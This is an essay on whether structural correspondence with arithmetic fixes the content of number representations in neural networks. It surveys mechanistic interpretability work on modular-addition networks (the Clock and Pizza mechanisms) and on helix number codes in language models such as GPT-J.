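# Whether structural resemblance to arithmetic can fix what a neural network's number states represent

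## What it would be for a network state to represent a number

Artificial neural networks that do arithmetic turn each number in their input into an internal pattern of activity. In many of these networks the patterns lie on circles, and moving around a circle carries out part of the addition. Language models encode numbers in a similar way. Philosophers of mind have long asked what makes a state of a brain or a machine about one thing rather than another. For these networks, the question is whether sharing the structure of arithmetic makes a state about numbers, or whether the state's content comes from something else, such as training that strengthened whatever led to accepted answers.

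In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Their modulus was 113, so inputs and answers both run from 0 to 112. After training, such a network answers 100 + 50 with 37, because 150 leaves a remainder of 37. That is correct for modular addition but 113 too low for ordinary addition. The two rules give the same answer whenever the sum is below 113, so we can't tell which one the network computes from its answering 20 + 30 with 50.

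Whether 37 is a mistake depends on what the network's states represent. It is a mistake if the output state represents the ordinary sum of 100 and 50, but correct if the states represent positions on a cycle of 113. It is also correct if the inputs represent whole numbers and the output represents the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Or the states may represent no numbers at all, only 113 symbols and a rule for which symbol goes with which pair. The form of the inputs makes this last reading more plausible than it may sound. Each input reaches the network as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a one in the place reserved for that input. The experimenters label these lists with numbers, but any two lists differ in the same way, so nothing in them marks 51 as the neighbour of 50 or 100 as larger than 50.

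### Vehicle, content and error

A representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that represents something, such as ink on paper or a pattern of activation in a network. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines when the vehicle is accurate or mistaken. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers who study networks' internals use the word "feature" for both. Sometimes it means a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. It is easy to confuse the two when discussing numbers. Saying that a network "puts 100 on a circle" means that a certain activation pattern lies on the circle, which leaves open what the pattern represents.

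Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes up the philosopher William Ramsey's objection that machine learning researchers apply the word "representation" to practically any causal step between input and output. In that sense, the adding network represents something by definition. Philosophers of cognitive science want a sense that explains behaviour and would support a claim such as "had the system not represented this property, it would have failed at the task".

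Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* uses an adding device to distinguish the vehicles of representation, here physical states, from their contents, here numbers. A physical system computes addition if its states can be mapped to numbers so that the states mapped to *n* and *m*, occurring one after the other, cause the state mapped to *n* + *m*. If we map each state of the network to the number the experimenters use for it, the condition fails for ordinary addition at 100 and 50, but holds for addition modulo 113 on nearly every pair. It would hold equally well if we mapped the states to the 113 notches of a wheel instead. As Egan remarks, such mappings are easy to find, so many theorists require some further relation between a state and what it represents.

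Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls the search for that relation the "content question", which asks what determines a representation's content. One of his examples is Charles Babbage's difference engine, a nineteenth-century calculating machine whose cogs and gears stand for numbers. For the engine, one can answer that the people who built it and read its dials supplied the meaning. The same answer is available for the adding network, whose inputs the experimenters named. But this answer cannot explain every representation. If all representations got their meaning from somebody's thoughts, those thoughts would have to get theirs from other thoughts, and so on without end. The question here is whether facts about the network, its training and its surroundings would fix a content without anyone assigning it.

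Any account of what it is for a network state to represent a number must allow the state to be wrong. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but if the two don't match, the rings are not a false claim about the tree's age. Egan cites the philosopher Fred Dretske for the view that a system has something approaching meaning only if it can get things wrong. This requirement rules out the simplest theory, on which a state represents whatever it carries information about, because such content could never be false. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, information in Dretske's sense is factive, which means that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so.

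Misrepresentation can also explain why a system fails. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a language model that wrongly marks the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has classed "waltzes" as a verb. The misrepresentation explains the failure and helps an engineer find its source. Suppose an adding network answers 100 + 50 with 37, and after damage it answers 38. On the modular reading, 37 is correct and some state inside the damaged network has gone wrong. On the reading as ordinary addition, both answers are wrong, and one would have to say that training had produced a device that misrepresents sums in a regular way. Nobody may redraw the mapping after each output to make that output true, since no network would then ever be mistaken.

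Whether an answer counts as a success or a failure can also depend on how the task is described. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that most people, who have not heard, go on writing "Warsaw". A language model that still completes a sentence about the capital with "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital and succeeded if its task is to predict the next word. Whether the answer 37 is a failure depends on the task description in much the same way.

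### Isomorphism and homomorphism

The most obvious relation between circles in a network and arithmetic is a structural correspondence. This is a mapping from vehicles to other items under which relations among the vehicles match relations among the items. The matching relations can be of different kinds. Williams explains that cells in the rat hippocampus that respond to neighbouring places tend to excite one another strongly, so connection strength corresponds to nearness in space. For addition, the relevant relation is a three-way one among two numbers and their sum.

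A clock face gives a case that one can check by hand. Call twelve o'clock 0, and map each hour to the angle through which the hour hand has turned from the top, 30 degrees for each hour. Nine o'clock goes to 270 degrees and five o'clock to 150. Now add on both sides of the mapping:

- Hours: 9 + 5 = 14, and taking away a full round of 12 leaves 2.
- Angles: 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, and taking away a full turn of 360 leaves 60.

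Two o'clock maps to 60 degrees, so adding first and then mapping gives the same result as mapping first and then adding. The same is true of every pair of hours. Each hour also has its own angle, so one can recover the hour from the angle. A one-to-one correspondence that preserves the relations in both directions, as this one does, is an isomorphism.

A homomorphism also preserves structure, but it may send several items to one. Map every whole number to its remainder after division by 12, and write *r*(*a*) for the remainder of *a* and ⊕ for addition on the clock. Then

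*r*(*a* + *b*) = *r*(*a*) ⊕ *r*(*b*)

for all whole numbers *a* and *b*. With 9 and 5 the left side is the remainder of 14, which is 2, and the right side is 9 ⊕ 5, also 2. With 21 and 17 the sum is 38, whose remainder is again 2, and the separate remainders are once more 9 and 5. Addition survives the mapping, but other things do not. The numbers 2, 14, 26 and 38 all land on 2, and nobody can recover from the 2 which of them it was. Order goes as well: 14 is greater than 9, while its remainder is smaller.

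A circle with 113 evenly spaced positions is isomorphic to the remainders modulo 113. The whole numbers map onto it only by a homomorphism, which sends 37 and 150 to the same position. The circle therefore fits modular arithmetic exactly and ordinary arithmetic only in part, and a theory of content must specify whether the closer fit determines what the circle represents.

### Reading a property from a state and showing its use

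Language models take in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numerals. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, for example, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. A network first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) adjusted during training. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, each embedding has 128 entries. The network then passes the vectors through one or more layers, which are stages of computation that combine and transform them, and the last stage gives every possible output a score. One can treat any of these vectors as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The circles lie in that space, or in a flat slice through it.

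Researchers find periodic patterns in number embeddings by putting the embeddings in numerical order and looking for waves. A component that repeats every ten numbers has period 10 and tracks the last decimal digit. A component with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found marked waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained language model they examined.

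A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's states. Fu and colleagues trained probes to recover a number's remainder from its embedding, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the remainder after division by ten, the probe scored 85 on a transformer, the design behind most current language models. On an LSTM, an older design, the probe did no better than chance, although the LSTM had learned from the same text and its wave of period 10 was stronger. The LSTM's embeddings for numbers with the same last digit were so scattered that the ten groups overlapped. So a simple classifier may fail to recover the last digit even when the analysis finds a wave of period 10.

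Even when a probe succeeds, the information it extracts may play no part in the network's own processing, because the experimenters added the probe. Williams illustrates the general point with an example from Shea. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in colour, and that these differences happen to correspond to some relation among things in the world. An observer could read that relation off the brain, but nobody would take the colours to represent anything, because no process in the brain responds to them.

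To show that a network uses a state, researchers intervene on the state and measure the effect on the output. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the wave components they believed their network relied on, its accuracy fell to chance. Deleting the other 95% of the components slightly improved performance. Harding builds this kind of test into an account of representation with three criteria: a pattern of activations should carry information about a property, the system should use that information in its task, and the pattern should be capable of misrepresenting the property. Experiments on the adding network can test the first two. The third brings back the question of what the state represents, because an experimenter must decide what would count as correct representation before identifying a misrepresentation. The deletions show that the output depends on the circle, but they would have had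 the same effect whether the circle stood for whole numbers, remainders or symbols.

### Why numbers are a special case

Many theories of content start from causal contact. Smoke indicates fire because fire produces it, and a cell in a rat's hippocampus can stand for a corner of the maze partly because it fires when the rat is there. On the usual philosophical view, numbers are abstract objects that have no location and cause nothing, so no signal can travel from the number one hundred to a network or a brain.

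Yetman uses mutual information, a statistical measure of how much the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It does not require that either variable cause the other, but it cannot distinguish between the candidates in the puzzle. Each of the 113 tokens goes with exactly one whole number from 0 to 112 and exactly one remainder modulo 113, so a state carries as much information about the number and the remainder as it does about the token. A state cannot carry this kind of information about facts of pure arithmetic, such as that 7 is prime, because they hold in every circumstance and leave no uncertainty to reduce.

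Williams discusses an argument by Bender and Koller that a system with access only to text could never represent coconuts, because it could not connect the word with the fruit. We can imagine giving such a system a camera and an arm so that it could encounter coconuts, but no equipment would put it in causal contact with the number one hundred. People have no causal contact with numbers either, so if people can still think about numbers, lack of contact cannot by itself disqualify a network. Unlike the small adding networks, though, people count things. A child who learns "three" encounters three apples and three stairs, whereas these networks have only ever had tokens and the answers marked as correct in training.

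Theories of content cannot appeal here to causal contact with numbers, which leaves four answers to consider. The first is that structure suffices, so a state represents a number because of its place in a system of states that mirrors the number system. The second is that a state's content is whatever must be true for behaviour guided by that state to succeed, where training labels or some other checker determine what counts as success. The third combines the first two and requires a correspondence that the network's processing responds to and that helps explain the network's success. Shea calls such a correspondence "exploited". The fourth is a doubt about the other three, that the states may represent nothing beyond written numerals. Fu and colleagues provide some grounds for this doubt. They counted how often each number token occurs in a body of text, without using a network, and found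 the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

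## How small networks trained on modular addition compute it

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how one trained network does modular addition. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and picks the answer whose angle matches the total. Researchers later called this the Clock circuit. Another group reported the same year that some networks add in a different way, and researchers still disagree over whether the two mechanisms are the same algorithm.

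The network is a one-layer transformer. Its attention stage combines the embeddings of the two inputs, and a block of 512 neurons processes the result. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of what it receives and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise (a rule called ReLU). A final set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into scores for the 113 possible answers, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Long after it had learned to answer those pairs correctly, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too, a delay called grokking. It therefore cannot simply have been looking up stored answers.

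### Adding angles for modulus 113

Choose a whole number *k*, the frequency, and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The number *a* then has the angle *wa*, and the embedding holds the coordinates of the point at that angle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Counting from 0 up to 113 takes the point round the circle exactly *k* times. The network combines the coordinates of the two inputs by the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

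cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Because 113 steps make a whole number of turns, 150 and 37 have the same cosine and sine, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths along a line. On a slide rule, 100 plus 50 would give 150 rather than 37.

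The network still has to turn the combined angle into an answer. It gives each candidate *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This is easy to compute because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed for each candidate *c* and can serve as weights. The score is 1 when *c* is the correct remainder and lower for every other candidate.

With *k* = 1, the number 100 lies at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees. The formulas give

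- cosine of the total: (0.7499)(−0.9354) − (−0.6615)(0.3536) = −0.7015 + 0.2339 = −0.4676
- sine of the total: (−0.6615)(−0.9354) + (0.7499)(0.3536) = 0.6188 + 0.2652 = 0.8840

These are the coordinates of the point at 117.9 degrees, where 37 lies, so 37 scores 1. Its neighbours 36 and 38 each score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. The right answer scores only 0.0015 higher, so a slight error anywhere in the computation could change the output.

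Any other single frequency gives the same narrow margin, because 113 is prime and the multiples of *k* still cover every position on the circle. But the highest-scoring wrong answers change. With *k* = 14, a step of 8 almost completes a whole number of turns (14 × 8 is 112), so the wrong answers closest in score to 37 are 29 and 45, while 38 scores only 0.71. By adding the scores from several frequencies, the network can separate the correct answer from wrong answers that score almost as high at a single frequency. The main network of Nanda and colleagues uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, 37 scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.6, so the margin grows from 0.0015 to about 2.4.

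### Evidence for the Clock circuit

If a network works like this, its weights should consist mostly of a few clean waves. Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embeddings, and that later stages made significant use of five of them. They could rebuild the weights between the neurons and the scores from ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%.

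For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing only sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The final weights combined the neurons' outputs in ten ways, and these combinations came close to cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) for each frequency, which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of the five score formulas explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

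A good fit can mislead if the network relies on what the formula leaves out. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas. Accuracy did not change, and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%. Removing the ten combinations from the neurons' outputs ruined the network's performance, as did deleting the waves themselves.

These results leave little doubt that the network's scores come from waves in *a* + *b*. It is less clear from them where the network multiplies a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other, as the angle-sum formulas require. A network built from weighted sums has no simple way to do this, but it might use attention, whose strength depends on the inputs, or the bend in the ReLU function.

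### The Pizza mechanism

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and varied the attention stage. In one network they held attention constant, so this stage could only add the two embeddings, not multiply them. The network still put the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy.

The network starts from the midpoint between the two inputs' positions on a circle. On a clock face, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies on the straight line through 1 and 7. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2, such as 3 and 11, lies on the same line. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the points nearest to that line fill two opposite slices, like slices of a pizza. To add, the network must work out which pair of slices the midpoint lies in.

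In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The second factor gives half the angle the network needs, and the first makes the midpoint lie closer to the centre the further apart the inputs are. A network can double the angle by means of absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for a candidate *c* then comes out as roughly

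|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on *a* − *b*. With modulus 113 and *k* = 1, for example, the sums 75 + 75 and 100 + 50 both equal 150, so the answer to both is 37. The Clock gives 37 a score of 1 each time. The Pizza gives it 1 for 75 + 75 but only 0.18 for 100 + 50, because 100 and 50 lie almost opposite each other. The problem is worse on a clock face, where numbers can lie exactly opposite each other. 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network cannot distinguish them. More circles help here too, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the next.

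Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting a network's embeddings down to a single circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at exactly the values of *a* − *b* where the Pizza formula predicts failure. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence, and with three circles it was always right. On one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

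Zhong and colleagues also measured how each score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. A network that only adds its embeddings must respond in the same way to a change in either, while a network that multiplies them generally will not. The similarity of the two responses was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the other. When they adjusted how much attention depended on the inputs, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, which also depended on the network's width.

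### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm

The case for a common mechanism begins with single neurons. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that in every design they trained, the weighted sum inside a typical first-layer neuron is close to

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves sideways. This expression has no product of *a* and *b* in it, unlike the formulas that Nanda and colleagues fitted to neuron outputs. The product can come from what the neuron does next. The algebra is simplest if the neuron squares its sum instead of applying ReLU, a simplification that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use in their theory. Squaring produces the term 2 cos(*wa* + φ) cos(*wb* + ψ), which contains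 the wave cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + φ + ψ). Suppose each neuron adds to the score of *c* in proportion to cos(*wc* + φ + ψ), and that the phases of many neurons are spread evenly. Most of the unwanted terms then cancel, and the total depends on how the two phases are related:

- If φ = ψ in every neuron, the total is proportional to cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).
- If φ and ψ vary independently, it is proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

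Equal phases give the Pizza's scores, except that the factor in *a* − *b* is squared, while independent phases give the Clock's. The same kind of neuron can therefore produce either pattern without multiplication in the attention stage. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for ReLU neurons with independent phases, the probability that the network gives the right answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

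Trained networks show this kind of arrangement. He et al. trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23 and found one frequency in each neuron, with phases spread almost evenly round the circle. They describe the result as a majority vote, in which each neuron gives a noisy signal and the noise cancels. Their network adds the two inputs before the neurons receive them, so each neuron's phases for the two inputs are equal by construction. With squaring neurons and all frequencies present, the scores peak at the right answer, and the leftover terms produce peaks half as high at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the smaller peaks would be at 87 and 100.

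In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) study the phases that transformers learn. They group neurons by frequency and examine the shape that each group's weighted sums, before ReLU, form as *a* and *b* run through all their values. They prove that equal phases give a flat disc, which consists of the midpoints that the Pizza uses. Independent phases give a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which each input has its own circle. Neither shape is the single circle of the Clock, which has one point for each sum.

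Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. Both contained the disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases were nearly equal whether attention was constant or learned. A simpler network without attention that added its inputs also formed a disc, while one that received the two inputs side by side formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", and that all these networks compute the same map from pairs of numbers to a circle of answers. The disc fits this account because adding the coordinates of the torus's two circles flattens the torus into a disc.

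The disc in the published Clock network is good evidence against the idea that attention finishes adding the angles before the neurons receive their input. It does not show that transformers with constant and learned attention are the same in every respect. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that the response test of Zhong and colleagues still separates the two kinds strongly on average, though not in every case. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also receive a wave in *a* + *b*, so attention does a little of the multiplying. Nanda and colleagues found cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) in the neurons' outputs, after ReLU, while the disc appears before ReLU, so a single network could show both.

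### The Chinese Remainder Theorem and the number of frequencies

McCracken and colleagues make the broader claim that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us replace addition modulo a large number with separate additions modulo its factors, as long as no two factors share a divisor greater than 1. For example, we can add 50 and 51 modulo 91 by using the factors 7 and 13. The inputs leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 7, so their sum leaves 3. They leave remainders of 11 and 12 when divided by 13, so their sum leaves 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves both 3 and 10 is 10, which matches 101 − 91.

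Since 113 is prime, the theorem cannot split up addition modulo 113. McCracken and colleagues propose that each wave does roughly what a factor would have done. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 has exactly the same value at all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. With modulus 113 and frequency 14, the numbers 29, 37 and 45 have only nearly the same angle. They call such a group an approximate coset. Frequency 42 groups 37 with 2 and 72 instead. Each of the five frequencies gives a group that contains the right answer, and no other number is close to the right answer in angle at all five.

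McCracken and colleagues prove that each first-layer neuron is active only on an approximate coset. This seems to add little to the description in terms of waves, because any neuron with a wave-shaped input is active on some stretch of its wave, and they acknowledge in an appendix that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem. Their experiments provide stronger support. In networks of one to four layers, they could replace neurons with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy across a wide range of training settings, though the later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. With modulus 66, the networks favoured frequencies that make the cosets exact, a result more closely linked to the theorem.

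Their claim about the number of frequencies rests on a separate argument. Suppose a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random for modulus *n*. McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every rival by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, whenever

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The bound on the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For modulus 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for an even chance and six for a 90% chance, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. The number of frequencies in trained networks also closely followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus grew.

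The proof shows that this many features are enough for a comfortable margin, not that they are necessary, although the abstract states that the networks "require only" this many. A single frequency is enough for a margin of 0.0015, and McCracken and colleagues note that networks occasionally learn such solutions. The bound also does not follow from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A number *n* has at most log₂ *n* prime factors, which grows similarly to the bound on features, but 113 is prime and the networks still use several frequencies. Nor does the proof predict how many frequencies a trained network will learn. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every available frequency, which for modulus 113 would be 56. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why extra layers or trainable embeddings reduce the number.

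### What these networks share

Most of this work agrees that the networks compute with waves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites seven earlier studies that found it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, in two-layer networks trained on a generalised form of the task, each neuron has one frequency and an output phase equal to the sum of its two input phases. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Every procedure that led to grokking produced the same wave computation, although the number of neurons carrying it ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256. They did not find the Pizza, but their networks received the two inputs side by side, the design in which Moisescu-Pareja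 and colleagues found a torus and almost no dependence on *a* − *b*. The Pizza's absence is therefore weak evidence about transformers.

The main exception comes from Zhong and colleagues, who found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained to perfect accuracy had circular embeddings by their measure. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the workings of these networks for later study. Their measure is strict. It requires each of the four leading directions in the embeddings to be an almost pure wave, so a network that mixed two waves in one direction would fail. Some of the exceptions may therefore use the same waves in a less obvious form, but this remains to be shown.

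The dispute over the middle of the network affects what one can say about structural correspondence. Where the embeddings are circular, each circle is isomorphic to the remainders modulo 113. On the disc, pairs of inputs with the same sum lie along a line, and pairs with different sums can nearly coincide at the centre, so there isn't one position for each sum. If the Clock description is right for some networks, they have an inner circle with one position per sum. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the first neurons receive no such circle, and any such circle would have to be after ReLU or in the final scores. The embedding circles also leave out part of the structure of the whole numbers. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, 37 is not next to 36 or 38 on any of the five circles.

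## How language models encode numbers and add them

Language models also place numbers on circles, but they combine the circles with a line along which numbers increase. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models trained on general text: GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 problems *a* + *b* with both numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Every number in these problems, including answers up to 198, is a single token for all three models.

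### The helix code

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with GPT-J's states for the numbers from 0 to 360, recorded after the first layer. The states contained strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the states also grew roughly in a straight line along the direction in which they varied most. At 100 there was a sharp jump, which suggests that GPT-J encodes three-digit numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the state for a number *a* as

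state(*a*) = *C* × *B*(*a*)

where *B*(*a*) is a list of nine quantities:

- *a* itself
- cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

*C* is a table of weights, fitted by regression, that turns the nine quantities into a vector the same length as the model's own. With only one period, the line and the circle together would trace an ordinary helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four periods a generalised helix. They are generally cautious about slow waves, but they included period 100 because its wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10.

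Addition works on all the components at once. In 37 + 25, for example, 37 lies at 252 degrees on the circle of period 10, and 25 lies at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle of period 100, the two numbers lie at 133.2 and 90 degrees, and the total of 223.2 is the position of 62. On the line, 37 and 25 add up to 62.

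Each component separates some numbers better than others. On the circle of period 100, 62 and 63 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could confuse them. On the circle of period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, and on the circle of period 2 they are opposite each other. Of the four circles, only the one of period 100 separates 62 from 72. All four put 62 and 162 in the same place, so only the line separates them.

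A line alone would be enough for addition if the number states were exact. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number states with an *R*² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and tried to add numbers by summing their positions on the line. For answers below 100, the total was nearest to the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of these problems right. This preliminary evidence led them to suggest that the circles protect the model against errors from imprecise states.

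The helix gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position. Its line preserves order, and its circles preserve remainders. The helix therefore matches ordinary arithmetic more closely than the circles in the modular networks do, at least over this range.

### Whether GPT-J uses the helix

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark applied activation patching, a causal intervention that copies a state from one run of a model into another. Suppose the first run is 23 + 45 and the second is 61 + 45. They replace the state at the token 61 with the state at the token 23 and measure how far the score for 68 rises. They then repeat the test with a reconstruction of the state for 23 from its position on the helix. If the reconstruction raises the score for 68 almost as much as the full state does, the helix captures most of what the model uses for this sum.

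They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve, and compared the helix with three alternatives. The first kept the circles but dropped the line. The second kept the nine principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. The third was a polynomial in *a* with nine terms. The table gives each method's average rise at the layer where it was largest.

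| Task | Helix | Principal components | Circles only | Polynomial | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| remainder of *a* after division by 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

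For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full state, compared with 74% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. The circles without the line recover 82%. That comparison is a weak test of the line, because both inputs are below 100 and the circle of period 100 gives each its own position.

For *a* × 1.5, the helix recovers only 66%, while the principal components recover 85%. The helix also does worse on division by 5 and on the equation. GPT-J's number states must therefore contain further structure that these tasks depend on. If a state's content depends on which structure the model uses, the same state on the number's token may represent different things in different tasks.

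Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a helix with nine adjustable terms could fit almost anything by shuffling the order of the numbers before fitting it. Patching in the shuffled version had no relevant effect on the answers. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%, it still did better than the principal components. Removing the helix directions from GPT-J's states damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state. The removal shows that GPT-J's addition depends on those directions, and the patching shows that they carry most of the information the model uses for it.

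### Four steps from the inputs to the answer

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Each layer contains 16 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of 16,384 neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in this model as four steps:

1. The model encodes *a* and *b* as helices on their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token, where the model will produce its answer.
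3. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn the two helices into a helix for *a* + *b*, with some help from attention heads.
4. The neurons in layers 19 to 27, together with a few heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

For the second step, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 20 of the 448 heads account for 84% of the combined effect of all the heads. Eleven of the 20 mainly pass on the helices for *a* and *b*. Another five, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, pass the helix for the sum to the output, and the remaining four do some of both.

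Evidence for the third and fourth steps comes from comparing the neurons' outputs with the helix for *a* + *b*. The match improves from layer 14 to layer 18, and these layers influence the answer mostly through later layers. The match gets worse from layer 19, where the neurons act more directly on the scores. At some layers, patching in the nine-term helix for *a* + *b* at the last token works better than patching in 27 principal components. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough to solve 80% of the problems when the experimenters hold all the others at their average values. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with formulas based on the helix preserves roughly three quarters of their performance.

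Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock algorithm, after the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues proposed for modular addition. But they could not isolate the computation inside the third step. They suppose that the neurons use the formulas for the sum of two angles, but acknowledge that, as the Pizza algorithm shows, there are many other ways to get from two circles to a third. The evidence establishes that layers 14 to 18 take in helices for *a* and *b* and produce a helix for their sum, but not whether the neurons add angles as the Clock does.

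The case is also weaker for Llama, the most accurate of the three models. Its states for *a* fit the helix well and pass the patching test, but the helix for *a* + *b* affects its answers less than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably adds by a modified method, and some of its neurons may instead apply partial rules.

### Similar codes in different model families

A number code shared by unrelated models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. It first measured whether pairs of numbers with similar embeddings in one model also have similar embeddings in another. Two models can agree on this measure even if they use different directions, as long as numbers are related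 to one another in the same way in both. For every pair of models, agreement was higher for numbers than for 1,000 randomly chosen word pieces.

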